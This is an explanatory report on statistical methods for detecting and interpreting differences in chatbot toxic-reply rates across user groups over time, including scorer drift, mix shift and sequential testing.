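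Below that limit, they use a Bayesian method. They first treat every possible rate as equally likely, then update on the counts and report the range that contains the true gap with 95% probability. The same method gives a range for a single group's rate, such as about 0.28% to 1.30% for group B if 6 of its 1,000 conversations are toxic. The starting assumption matters when events are rare. With no toxic conversations among 500, the average estimate would still be 0.20%, twice group A's rate. An operator with past data can start from typical past rates instead.

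### When the sample contains no toxic replies

A small sample with no toxic conversations doesn't show that the true rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no toxic conversation among n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So after n conversations with no toxic reply, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is 0.1% for 3,000 conversations and 0.6% for 500, so 500 conversations from group B with no toxic reply would not rule out the sixfold rise in the running example.

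Some failures are even rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. To avoid generating so many answers, it samples from a second model that is more likely to produce harmful ones, then corrects for the difference between the two models. An operator could use this method when replaying prompts, but not on logged replies.

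*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes issuing a certificate of fairness when the data are consistent with no disparity in any group. This rule makes a certificate easiest to earn with very little data, because a small sample can be consistent with no disparity even when a large one exists. A better rule would require the data to rule out every disparity above some tolerable size.

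### Many conversations from one user

The calculations so far treat conversations as independent, but conversations with the same user tend to be alike. In the first month, group B has 50 toxic conversations. If one user who repeatedly provokes the chatbot has another 50, B's rate doubles to 0.20% even though nobody else's experience has changed.

The design effect measures how much this dependence inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula:

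design effect = 1 + ρ × (average conversations per user − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between conversations with the same user. It is 0 if those conversations are no more alike than conversations with different users, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Suppose group B's 50,000 conversations come from 5,000 users with 10 each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so the 50,000 conversations give about as much information as 26,300 independent ones. The requirement of 23,500 conversations rises to about 44,700. The formula assumes that users have similar numbers of conversations, and a few very heavy users would increase the design effect further.

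The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%, so an operator has to measure how strongly the results in its own data depend on each other.

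Ignoring dependence between data points can also change a conclusion. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the errors of five speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, combinations such as being a Black man seemed to have an effect beyond the separate effects of race and gender. When they averaged each speaker's errors first, the separate effects remained, but the evidence for an additional effect disappeared.

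A simple remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and recomputing the metric each time. Because conversations from the same user may be related, the operator draws whole users with all their conversations, as *evalci* does for related test questions. This works poorly with few users, however many conversations they have. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters (here, users) as the usual minimum for such methods and notes that with 11 to 20, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time can give them 8% to 12% of the time.

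Dependence helps in counterfactual replay. Both replies in a pair come from the same prompt, so the operator can analyse the difference between their scores, as Miller recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. If the two scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of prompts needed.

### Why the largest gap is usually too large

With more than two groups, a dashboard often highlights the gap between the highest and lowest rates. On average, random errors make this gap larger than the true one, because the highest measured rate is probably an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate. If five groups have the same true rate of 0.2% and 5,000 scored conversations each, the expected count of toxic conversations is 10 per group, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. On average, the highest of five such counts exceeds the lowest by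 2.3 standard deviations, or about 7 conversations. The expected gap is therefore about 0.15 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. The group with the highest count will typically seem to get toxic replies about twice as often as the group with the lowest.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated six common summaries of differences between groups, including the max-min gap and ratio, and found that all of them were too high on average. Dividing the same data into more groups increased the error. If the operator split the 25,000 conversations in the example into ten groups instead of five, the expected gap would rise to about 0.27 points. A chatbot could therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages.

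For one of the six summaries, the variance of the groups' rates, Lum and colleagues derived the size of the error exactly. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, which is the square of each group's standard error, averaged over the groups. The correction subtracts the second part:

corrected variance = measured variance − average sampling variance

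Suppose the five groups have 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 toxic conversations, so their rates run from 0.12% to 0.28%. The measured variance is 0.0040 (in squared percentage points). The sampling variance of a rate is p(1 − p) ÷ n, which also averages 0.0040. Subtracting the sampling variance from the measured variance leaves a corrected variance of approximately zero, so chance can explain all the variation. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues report zero.

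If an operator uses the bootstrap to put error bars on this variance, the correction has to be about twice as large, because the bootstrap resamples data that already contain random error and adds about as much again. In a simulation of 100 groups that the model treated equally, the 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance. With the double correction, 99.7% did. Lum and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether people earn over $50,000. Without the correction, its true positive rate (the share of high earners it identified) seemed to vary significantly by race and by age, but with the double correction, the data were consistent with no variation.

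The correction doesn't apply to the max-min gap. To judge that gap, the operator can shuffle the group labels among users many times and record the max-min gap after each shuffle, which shows how large a gap chance alone produces. In the five-group example, if each conversation came from a different user, the gap would have to exceed about 0.24 points to be significant at the 5% level. It also helps to measure the worst-looking group again on new conversations, because a bad result due to chance is unlikely to recur.

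### Many groups, many chances of a false alarm

Testing each group separately creates a related problem. If the operator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no disparity exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing each of ten language groups with all other users takes only ten tests, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. (Repeating the tests every week adds further chances of a false alarm, which the next section covers.)

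The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.25%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. This stricter threshold lowers power, so the operator would need about 44,700 conversations from each group instead of 23,500 to detect the doubling from 0.10% to 0.20% with the same 80% power.

False discovery control instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit, then flags that group and all those before it. The table shows the five smallest p-values from an invented set of 20 tests. The other 15 are all above 5%.

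| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 0.90% | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 3.00% | 0.25% | 1.25% |

Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that Benjamini–Hochberg's weaker guarantee is good enough for flagging possible problems, because a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a group is well treated. For assurances, they limit the chance of making even one mistake. This distinction suits a chatbot operator, since a false flag takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a false assurance could leave a problem in place for months.

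Cherian and Candès applied false discovery control to COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which the false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false on average. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès traced this disparity to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group under 25.

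With either correction, the operator has to count every test it ran. If it tests 20 groups and reports only the three with the largest disparities, correcting for three tests gives far too many false alarms.

### Borrowing data from other groups

Combinations of attributes quickly produce groups too small to measure separately. Herlihy and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 hospital records of diabetes patients, of which 2,689 were for women, 620 for women over 80 and only 6 for Hispanic women over 80. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other". Partial pooling keeps them by combining a group's own rate with the overall rate:

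pooled estimate = overall rate + w × (group's measured rate − overall rate)

w = true variance between groups ÷ (true variance between groups + group's sampling variance)

The corrected variance from Lum and colleagues can serve as the true variance between groups. Suppose the overall rate is 0.20% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by 0.10 percentage points. A group with 3 toxic conversations out of 500 has a measured rate of 0.60%. The sampling variance of that rate is about four times the variance between groups, so the weight on the measured rate, w, is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 0.28%. A group with 300 toxic conversations out of 50,000 has the same measured rate, but its w is 0.96 and its pooled estimate is 0.58%.

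A regression can give a better guess than the overall rate does. It estimates separate effects for attributes such as age, race and gender, and uses them to predict the rate for a small group such as older Hispanic women. Herlihy and colleagues also include a term for each combination, so the estimate for a group with enough data can differ from the prediction. In their tests on hospital data, their method was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. It also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower without making them less reliable.

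*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also uses data from other organisations that use the same model. In a test with census data from 50 US states and territories, this roughly halved the typical error compared with measuring each group separately. In a speech recognition test, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Neither team tested its method on events as rare as toxic replies, and *SureMap* assumes roughly bell-shaped errors, so the gains could be smaller for a chatbot.

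The main objection to pooling is that it can hide a group that differs from the rest. If the small group in the example has a true toxic rate of 0.60%, its pooled estimate will still average about 0.28%. Regression has a similar weakness. In the earlier example where only Black men and White women had a high toxic rate, race and gender had no separate effects, so a regression would pull the estimates for all four groups towards 0.35%. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. They advise looking at confidence intervals as well as the estimates.

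Pooling is still useful when there are many small groups, because the unpooled rates would exaggerate the differences between most of them. But the operator should show each group's raw counts next to the pooled estimate, and collect more data from any group whose raw counts don't rule out an unacceptable rate.

### Significant but trivial

Very large samples lead to the opposite mistake, reading too much into a significant disparity. Suppose a much bigger chatbot has 50 million scored conversations from each of two groups, with toxic rates of 0.100% and 0.102%. If the conversations are independent, the p-value is about 0.2%, so the disparity is statistically significant, but it amounts to only 20 additional toxic conversations per million. It may not even come from the model. A difference of 0.002 percentage points between the scorer's false positive rates for the two groups would have the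 same effect, and collecting more data would not remove that error.

A p-value depends on both the size of the disparity and the size of the sample, so the operator should always report the disparity itself with a confidence interval. The operator can also decide in advance how large a disparity to tolerate, and test whether the true one is larger. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops tests for this purpose. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 points. With 10,000 conversations from each group in the running example, the measured gap would be about 0.50 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.66, well above the tolerance. A uniform sample of 20,000 would contain only 1,000 conversations from group B, which would widen the interval to roughly 0.02 to 0.98. The operator could then conclude that a disparity exists, but not that it exceeds the tolerance.

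The choice of tolerance should depend on how harmful the toxic replies are and how many people receive them. Statistics can't determine the right value. Even a gap of 0.10 points would allow group B to receive toxic replies twice as often as group A.

Tang and colleagues distinguish between formally declaring a violation and screening for early warnings. Their test for declaring a violation gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time in large samples. With the settings they used, their most sensitive screening test raises an alarm about 13% of the time when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance, but it misses fewer real violations. The extra false alarms are reasonable if an alarm only leads someone to read more conversations.

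## How can a real change over time be told from a change in users or in the scorer?

Even when a rise in group B's toxic-reply rate is far too large to be chance, the model may not have started to treat group B worse. The cause may be a model change, where the system now gives different replies to the same messages. It may also be a mix shift, where different people use the system or the same people ask for different things, which can move the rate even if the model behaves as before. Or it may be scorer drift, where the scorer starts giving different scores to the same texts.

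Model change includes updates to retrieval and safety layers, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists changes to the tools a model can use and to its refusal policy. An operator should keep a dated log of all these changes. If the rate jumps on the day a safety filter changes, the operator should examine the filter first.

The operator can separate the causes by saving a set of conversations from an earlier month and returning to it later. The table shows what the operator would find if only one cause were present.

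| Cause | Saved replies, scored again | Saved prompts, answered by the current model | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model change | Same rate | New rate | New rate |
| Mix shift | Same rate | Same rate | New rate |
| Scorer drift | New rate | New rate | New rate |

Several causes can coincide, so it makes sense to check the saved replies first. If their scores have changed, the scorer has changed, and the rest of the dashboard can't be compared with earlier months until the operator has corrected for that. For a planned update, a random trial gives the clearest answer. If a randomly chosen half of users get the new model in the same week, both halves have the same scorer and, apart from chance, the same mix of users, so any difference beyond chance comes from the model.

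### When users ask for different things

Suppose the chatbot gives toxic replies in 1.0% of conversations where users ask for a story, and in 0.05% of all others. Between two months, story requests grow from 10% to 30% of group B's conversations.

| | Share, first month | Share, second month | Toxic rate, both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 10% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Other tasks | 90% | 70% | 0.05% |
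| Group B's overall rate | 0.145% | 0.335% | – |

Group B's rate more than doubles, although the chatbot has not become worse at any task. If group A's habits stay the same, a disparity also appears between two groups that get identical treatment on each task. (A later section discusses whether such a disparity is a harm.)

The operator can split any change in a group's rate into two parts, adding up the following over all tasks:

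change in rate = (change in share × average rate) + (average share × change in rate)

Each average is taken over the two months. The first part is the mix shift, and the second is the change within tasks. Here the mix shift is 0.20 × 1.0% for stories plus −0.20 × 0.05% for other tasks, or 0.19 percentage points, which is the whole rise. The change within tasks is zero.

Suppose the toxic rate for stories had also risen, from 1.0% to 1.2%. Group B's overall rate would then have reached 0.395%, a rise of 0.25 points. By the formula, 0.21 points of that rise come from the change in mix and 0.04 from the higher toxic rate for stories. The split depends partly on which shares the formula uses. With the first month's shares instead of the average, the higher rate accounts for only 0.02 points, and with the second month's shares it accounts for 0.06. An operator should use the same version every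 time.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a rise in toxicity. If stories fell from 30% to 10% of group B's conversations while the toxic rate doubled for every task, to 2.0% for stories and 0.10% for the rest, the overall rate would drop from 0.335% to 0.29%. The operator can avoid this by plotting a standardised rate, which weights each month's task rates by the same task shares. With stories fixed at 30%, the standardised rate doubles from 0.335% to 0.67%.

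Both methods need enough data on each task. In a sample of 1,000 conversations from group B, about 100 would be stories, and only one of those would be toxic. Both methods also depend on how well the categories separate different kinds of tasks. If users switch from bedtime stories to horror stories, the category stays the same, so the calculation wrongly counts the shift as a change in the model.

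The harm itself causes some mix shifts. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, describe how this could happen with voice assistants, which have served native speakers of English better than others. If non-native speakers give up on the product, the company collects even less of their speech to train on, and the service gets worse for those who remain. These departures can look like an improvement on a dashboard. In an earlier example, half of group B wrote in a strong dialect and had a toxic-reply rate of 1.0%, while the other half had a rate of 0.2%. If half of the dialect writers left, the group's rate would fall from 0.60% to 0.47% without anyone being treated better. An operator should plot the number of active users in each group next to the rate.

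### What happened when Perspective changed

The best-documented case of scorer drift involves Perspective API and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its makers used Perspective to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Developers have since used the prompts to test how readily models produce toxic text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring.

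The number of prompts that counted as toxic, with a score above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a net reduction of 49%, but its counts give 46%. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the range fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. A sentence about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about an Indian woman from 0.84 to 0.01. Scores rose for some compound swear words that the old version had missed. But even when an update improves the scorer, scores from before and after it can't be compared directly, and the change can look like progress on fairness. If a chatbot operator had been using the old version, users in countries such as Indonesia and India would probably have had many of the false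 alarms. When Jigsaw retrained the scorer, the measured toxic rate for those users would have dropped with no change in the replies they received.

The update also reordered a public ranking. HELM, a benchmark that covered 37 language models at the time, scored each model's output when the model joined and did not rescore it later, so its table mixed results from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, after HELM had been running for only about six months, the share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

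The same problem has affected research on making models less toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original output of one technique, UDDIA, a few months after a conference had accepted its paper, and the expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that explained the drop. A new technique tested with the current scorer and compared with UDDIA's published figure would have had an advantage of almost ten points from the start.

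Jigsaw announced some updates to Perspective in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all, and users could not ask for an older version. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and the company offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody can score old and new texts with Perspective to see whether a rate has changed. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which people can use to compare a new scorer with Perspective on public data. To make the same comparison for its own users, an operator has to score their conversations with Perspective before the service closes.

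### Keeping old and new figures comparable

The simplest protection is to pin the scorer, or use one fixed version of it. An operator that runs an open-weight classifier on its own machines can keep it unchanged for years. With a commercial service, whether the version stays fixed depends on the provider. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation tool as "omni-moderation-latest", and that the model behind this name may change. For an LLM judge, the operator has to pin the written rubric and the settings as well as the model, since rewording an instruction can change the scores as much as switching models can.

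A scorer pinned in 2026 would gradually miss more of what people find offensive as insults change, and perhaps more in some groups' slang than in others'. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain Perspective, but they object to the lack of version numbers and notice.

An operator can check whether the scorer has changed by rescoring a frozen reference set, a fixed collection of texts, at regular intervals. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend one for benchmarks such as HELM. If its scores change, they propose that the benchmark's maintainers must rescore every earlier model, or else mark or remove the outdated results. Many classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so even one changed score can reveal an update. An LLM judge's scores may vary from one run to the next, so the operator first has to measure that variation.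 To measure how an update affects scores for each user group, the operator needs a larger set with enough text from every group.

When the operator does replace the scorer, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Suppose both score the same month of conversations, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer | 0.40% | 0.80% | 0.40 points |
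| New scorer | 0.30% | 0.35% | 0.05 points |

The overlap shows that the switch alone removed 0.35 points. Without it, the operator might have announced that it had almost eliminated the disparity. Human reviewers can read the conversations on which the scorers disagree and decide which scorer was right.

Multiplying group A's old figures by 0.75 and group B's by 0.44 isn't a reliable way to convert them, because these factors hold only for that month's mix of conversations. If the operator has kept the text, it can rescore the earlier months with the new scorer instead. But privacy law and promises to users may require it to delete conversations long before it needs to rescore them. A smaller archive from volunteers who have agreed to long-term storage would be a reasonable compromise, though it would represent other users less well. Hartmann and colleagues' archive has a similar limit,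 because it contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available.

The tests can change as well as the scorer, which is partly why OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards. The GPT-6 Astra card compares the new model with the latest versions of older models, so an older model's score can differ from its launch score even though its name is the same. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected the new model's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration, and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. Anyone who builds a trend from such cards has to take all the figures from one card and note that card's date.

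### Did the system change, or the judge?

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the frozen reference set into an automatic test for LLM judges. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of texts, called anchors. As new conversations arrive, the current judge also scores an anchor at regular intervals, and the software tracks the difference between the judge's score and the human one. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a shift in this difference must come from the judge, not from a worse chatbot.

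The software runs one alarm on the anchors and another on the live scores. If only the live alarm sounds, the software attributes the change to the system. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the live one, it attributes the change to the judge. The wait is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, and may set off the live alarm before enough anchors have been scored. The operator therefore has to score anchors often enough for their alarm to sound within that wait.

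Li tested the method on two real changes to the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the software detected judge drift in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the software was right in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 items, and in all 240 runs on a second set of data. If the system and the judge change at about the same time, the software reports only the change in the judge. The operator then has to repair the judge and rescore the conversations to find out whether the system changed too.

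Li also found that when quality fell slightly in only one topic, a monitor that combined all topics never detected the drop, whether the better judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same amount of judging. The same reasoning applies to user groups and to the anchors.

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when users start to write differently, and old anchors can't reveal this. *DriftGuard* (2026), a design for systems that moderate toxic posts, therefore compares each new batch of texts with a reference batch on five signals: the general distribution of language, the amount of harm aimed at identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxic risk it assigns and the toxic texts it misses. The first signal can show that the language has changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. Missed toxic texts matter most,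 but counting them requires correct labels. The offline experiments had these labels, but a live system would have to use delayed human reviews or indirect signs, such as disagreement between models.

### Why a weekly test gives so many false alarms

Testing one group many times produces false alarms, just as testing many groups does (see the previous section). If the operator runs an independent test every week at the 5% level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. With ten groups, the operator should expect 26 false alarms a year. People who get a false alarm every other week will soon stop reading the conversations behind the alarms.

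Repeated tests on overlapping data also produce false alarms, even though the tests are not independent. Li simulated repeating a standard test on the most recent observations each time a new one arrives, which the paper describes as common industry practice. This gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which the judge never changed. In the runs with a real change, 16 of the 60 detections came before the change happened.

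A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, uses a much stricter limit. The operator first measures the normal level and its variation over a stable period, then sets the limit three standard deviations above the normal level. Suppose the operator scores 10,000 of group B's conversations each week and normally finds 10 toxic ones. The standard deviation is about 3.2, so 20 or more toxic conversations would trigger an alarm. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 290 weeks, which means a 16% chance of at least one in a year.

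If the toxic rate rose sixfold, to about 60 toxic conversations a week, the count would almost certainly cross the chart's limit in the first week. The chart is poor at detecting small rises. If the weekly average rose from 10 to 15, the count in a given week would have only about a one-in-eight chance of crossing the limit.

A cumulative chart is better at detecting a sustained rise. Each week, the operator adds the count minus 12 to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. At the normal 10 a week, the total keeps returning to zero. At 15 a week, it climbs by about 3 a week until it crosses a limit, which the operator can set by simulating many years without any change. These charts depend heavily on the stable period being typical. In Li's experiments, a carefully tuned detector of this kind kept false alarms within its target but detected one real change, a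 switch to a more lenient judge, only 8% of the time.

The normal level may also need updating as the product changes. But an operator that resets it every month will never get an alarm about slow deterioration, because each month's slightly worse rate becomes the new normal level.

### A test that stays valid at every look

An operator would like to check the results whenever it wants, stop as soon as the evidence is strong, and still keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, show how to do this by imagining a gambler who suspects that a system treats two groups differently. For a chatbot, the procedure would work as follows:

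1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of conversations, one from each group, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, using only past results. A positive stake is a bet that group B gets more toxic replies.
3. The operator scores the pair, counting a toxic conversation as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ × (B's score − A's score).
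4. If the wealth reaches 20, the alarm sounds. Otherwise the gambler bets again.

With a stake of 0.5, the wealth changes like this:

| Result of the pair | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both harmless, or both toxic | 1 |
| Only B's conversation toxic | 1.5 |
| Only A's conversation toxic | 0.5 |

If the two groups have the same toxic rate, the second and third results are equally likely, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the gambler can't profit on average, whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the operator looks and however long the test runs. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would end up with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts at 1 and in which wealth can't become negative. For a different error rate α, the alarm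 sounds when wealth reaches 1/α.

If the rates differ, a gambler who bets sensibly tends to make money. With the running example's rates of 0.10% and 0.60% and a constant stake of 0.5 on group B, the gambler's wealth would reach 20 after about 1,800 pairs on average. The operator doesn't know in advance which group is worse off, so Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after each result.

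They compared the betting method with repeated standard tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Standard tests without a correction were occasionally faster, but only when their false alarm rate was above 50%. With a correction for repeated testing, the standard tests usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within its guaranteed error rate, while even the corrected standard tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

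The test suits a deployed chatbot in several ways. The toxic rates may rise and fall over time, as long as they are the same in both groups whenever the system is fair. The operator can reweight the results if it samples some users more heavily than others. It can also subtract a tolerance from the difference before each bet. If a small gap has existed for years, setting the tolerance equal to that gap lets the operator test whether the gap has widened. However, a disparity that lasts for a week and then disappears may not make the gambler rich enough to trigger an alarm. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because a mix shift or a change in the scorer can open a gap between the measured rates just as a model change can.

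Some monitors report the size of the gap between groups instead of raising an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues built one that gives a new estimate, with a confidence interval, after every event. In their main example, a simulated bank makes loans to two groups, and the monitor tracks the difference between the groups' average credit scores. Each repayment raises the borrower's score by one point and each default lowers it by one, so the monitor can calculate how each loan shifts the average. Each update took about 3 microseconds, and the estimates matched the true gap. They also showed, as a single check would not have, that a bank that only maximised its profit became fairer in the long run than one that gave qualified applicants in both groups the same chance of a loan.

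Using the monitor requires knowing how each event changes the group, which is easy for invented credit scores but much harder for a chatbot's users. Its guarantee is also weaker than the betting test's. Each interval has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true gap at that moment, but the chance that all of them do is lower. The intervals are therefore suitable for estimating the current gap but a poor basis for an alarm that sounds the first time one of them excludes zero. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) presents a monitor for outsiders who can see only part of a system. It assumes that the system's overall behaviour is stable, so it is better suited to measuring a constant disparity than to detecting a new one.

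### Ten years of gaps in surgical predictions

Medicine has much longer records than chatbots do. Medical researchers use the term "fairness drift", which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance drifting differently in different subpopulations. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models' performance by race and by sex in every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They worked from past records, so no doctor relied on these models.

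One set of models stayed as it was in 2013, so a model change can't explain its drift. The causes must be changes in the patients, in their treatment or in how hospitals recorded the outcomes, which is the equivalent here of a change in the scorer. For example, the share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

The gap in accuracy between men and women widened in all three unchanged models. The clearest drift by race was in the pneumonia model, which became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. The readmission model also became less accurate overall, but its gaps by race remained stable.

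The pneumonia model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted risks match what actually happens, got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap between them. An operator that plotted only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

Davis and colleagues also followed a second set of models, which they updated whenever calibration slipped for patients as a whole, with unpredictable effects on the gaps. For readmission, updating brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to near its original size. For deaths, it only slowed the widening, and for pneumonia it made no difference. Updating the pneumonia model made it more accurate for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. It also improved calibration more for men than for women, which undid the earlier narrowing. Men had ten times as many operations as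 women, so an update chosen for the best overall result will mostly fit men.

The study has two weaknesses that any operator would share. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they partly compensated by using a 1% significance threshold instead of 5%. Even with 1.74 million operations, splitting the data by quarter left too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and White.

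## What differences between user groups have been measured in chatbots?

The published evidence on chatbots is more limited than the ten years of surgical records. Most of it covers a few models at a single point in time, and researchers have used different signals of who the user is, such as a first name, a stated age or a dialect. The most detailed work is OpenAI's study of first names, in which Eloundou and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT prompts under different names. OpenAI has since used the method to test many of its new models.

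### Fairness to the person asking

Research on algorithmic fairness has mostly dealt with people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness, and they use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the chatbot's user. They expect first-person fairness to matter more for chatbots, since people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

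The researchers chose names as the signal partly because ChatGPT often has access to them. It can store a name through its memory feature, or users can enter one in a profile called custom instructions. At the time of the study, a name was available in about 15% of chats. Social scientists have long varied names to detect bias. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, fictitious job applicants with names like Emily or Greg had a 50% higher callback rate than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

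ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote the prompts in English between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. A language model checked about 11.4 million prompts against a list of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and about 30% fitted one. The researchers kept up to 20,000 prompts for each task, plus a random sample of 100,000 from all the prompts, for a total of 1.1 million.

To look for gender stereotypes, they took these steps with each prompt:

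1. The model being tested answers the prompt with a woman's name in its memory or profile, and again with a man's name.
2. GPT-4o, the LLM judge, sees both replies but not the names. It decides whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite would be, or whether neither would.
3. The judge sees the replies again in the opposite order, and the researchers average the two results.
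4. The researchers compare the judge's answer with the names that the model actually had.

In early trials, researchers told the judge which group had received each reply. The judge then labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups from the judge reduced this problem.

### Subtracting the stereotypes that arise by chance

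A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a pair of replies can look stereotyped by accident. One prompt in a public dataset asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a harmful stereotype. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore use a net rate:

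net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

The table compares this case with one in which the name matters. The percentages are invented.

| | Women's names get teaching projects | Men's names get teaching projects | Fits the stereotype | Reverses it | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name has no effect | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Name has an effect | 50% | 5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 45% |

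When only two replies are possible, the net rate is the difference between the first two columns. Without this subtraction, a model whose replies did not depend on users' names would appear to stereotype a quarter of its users.

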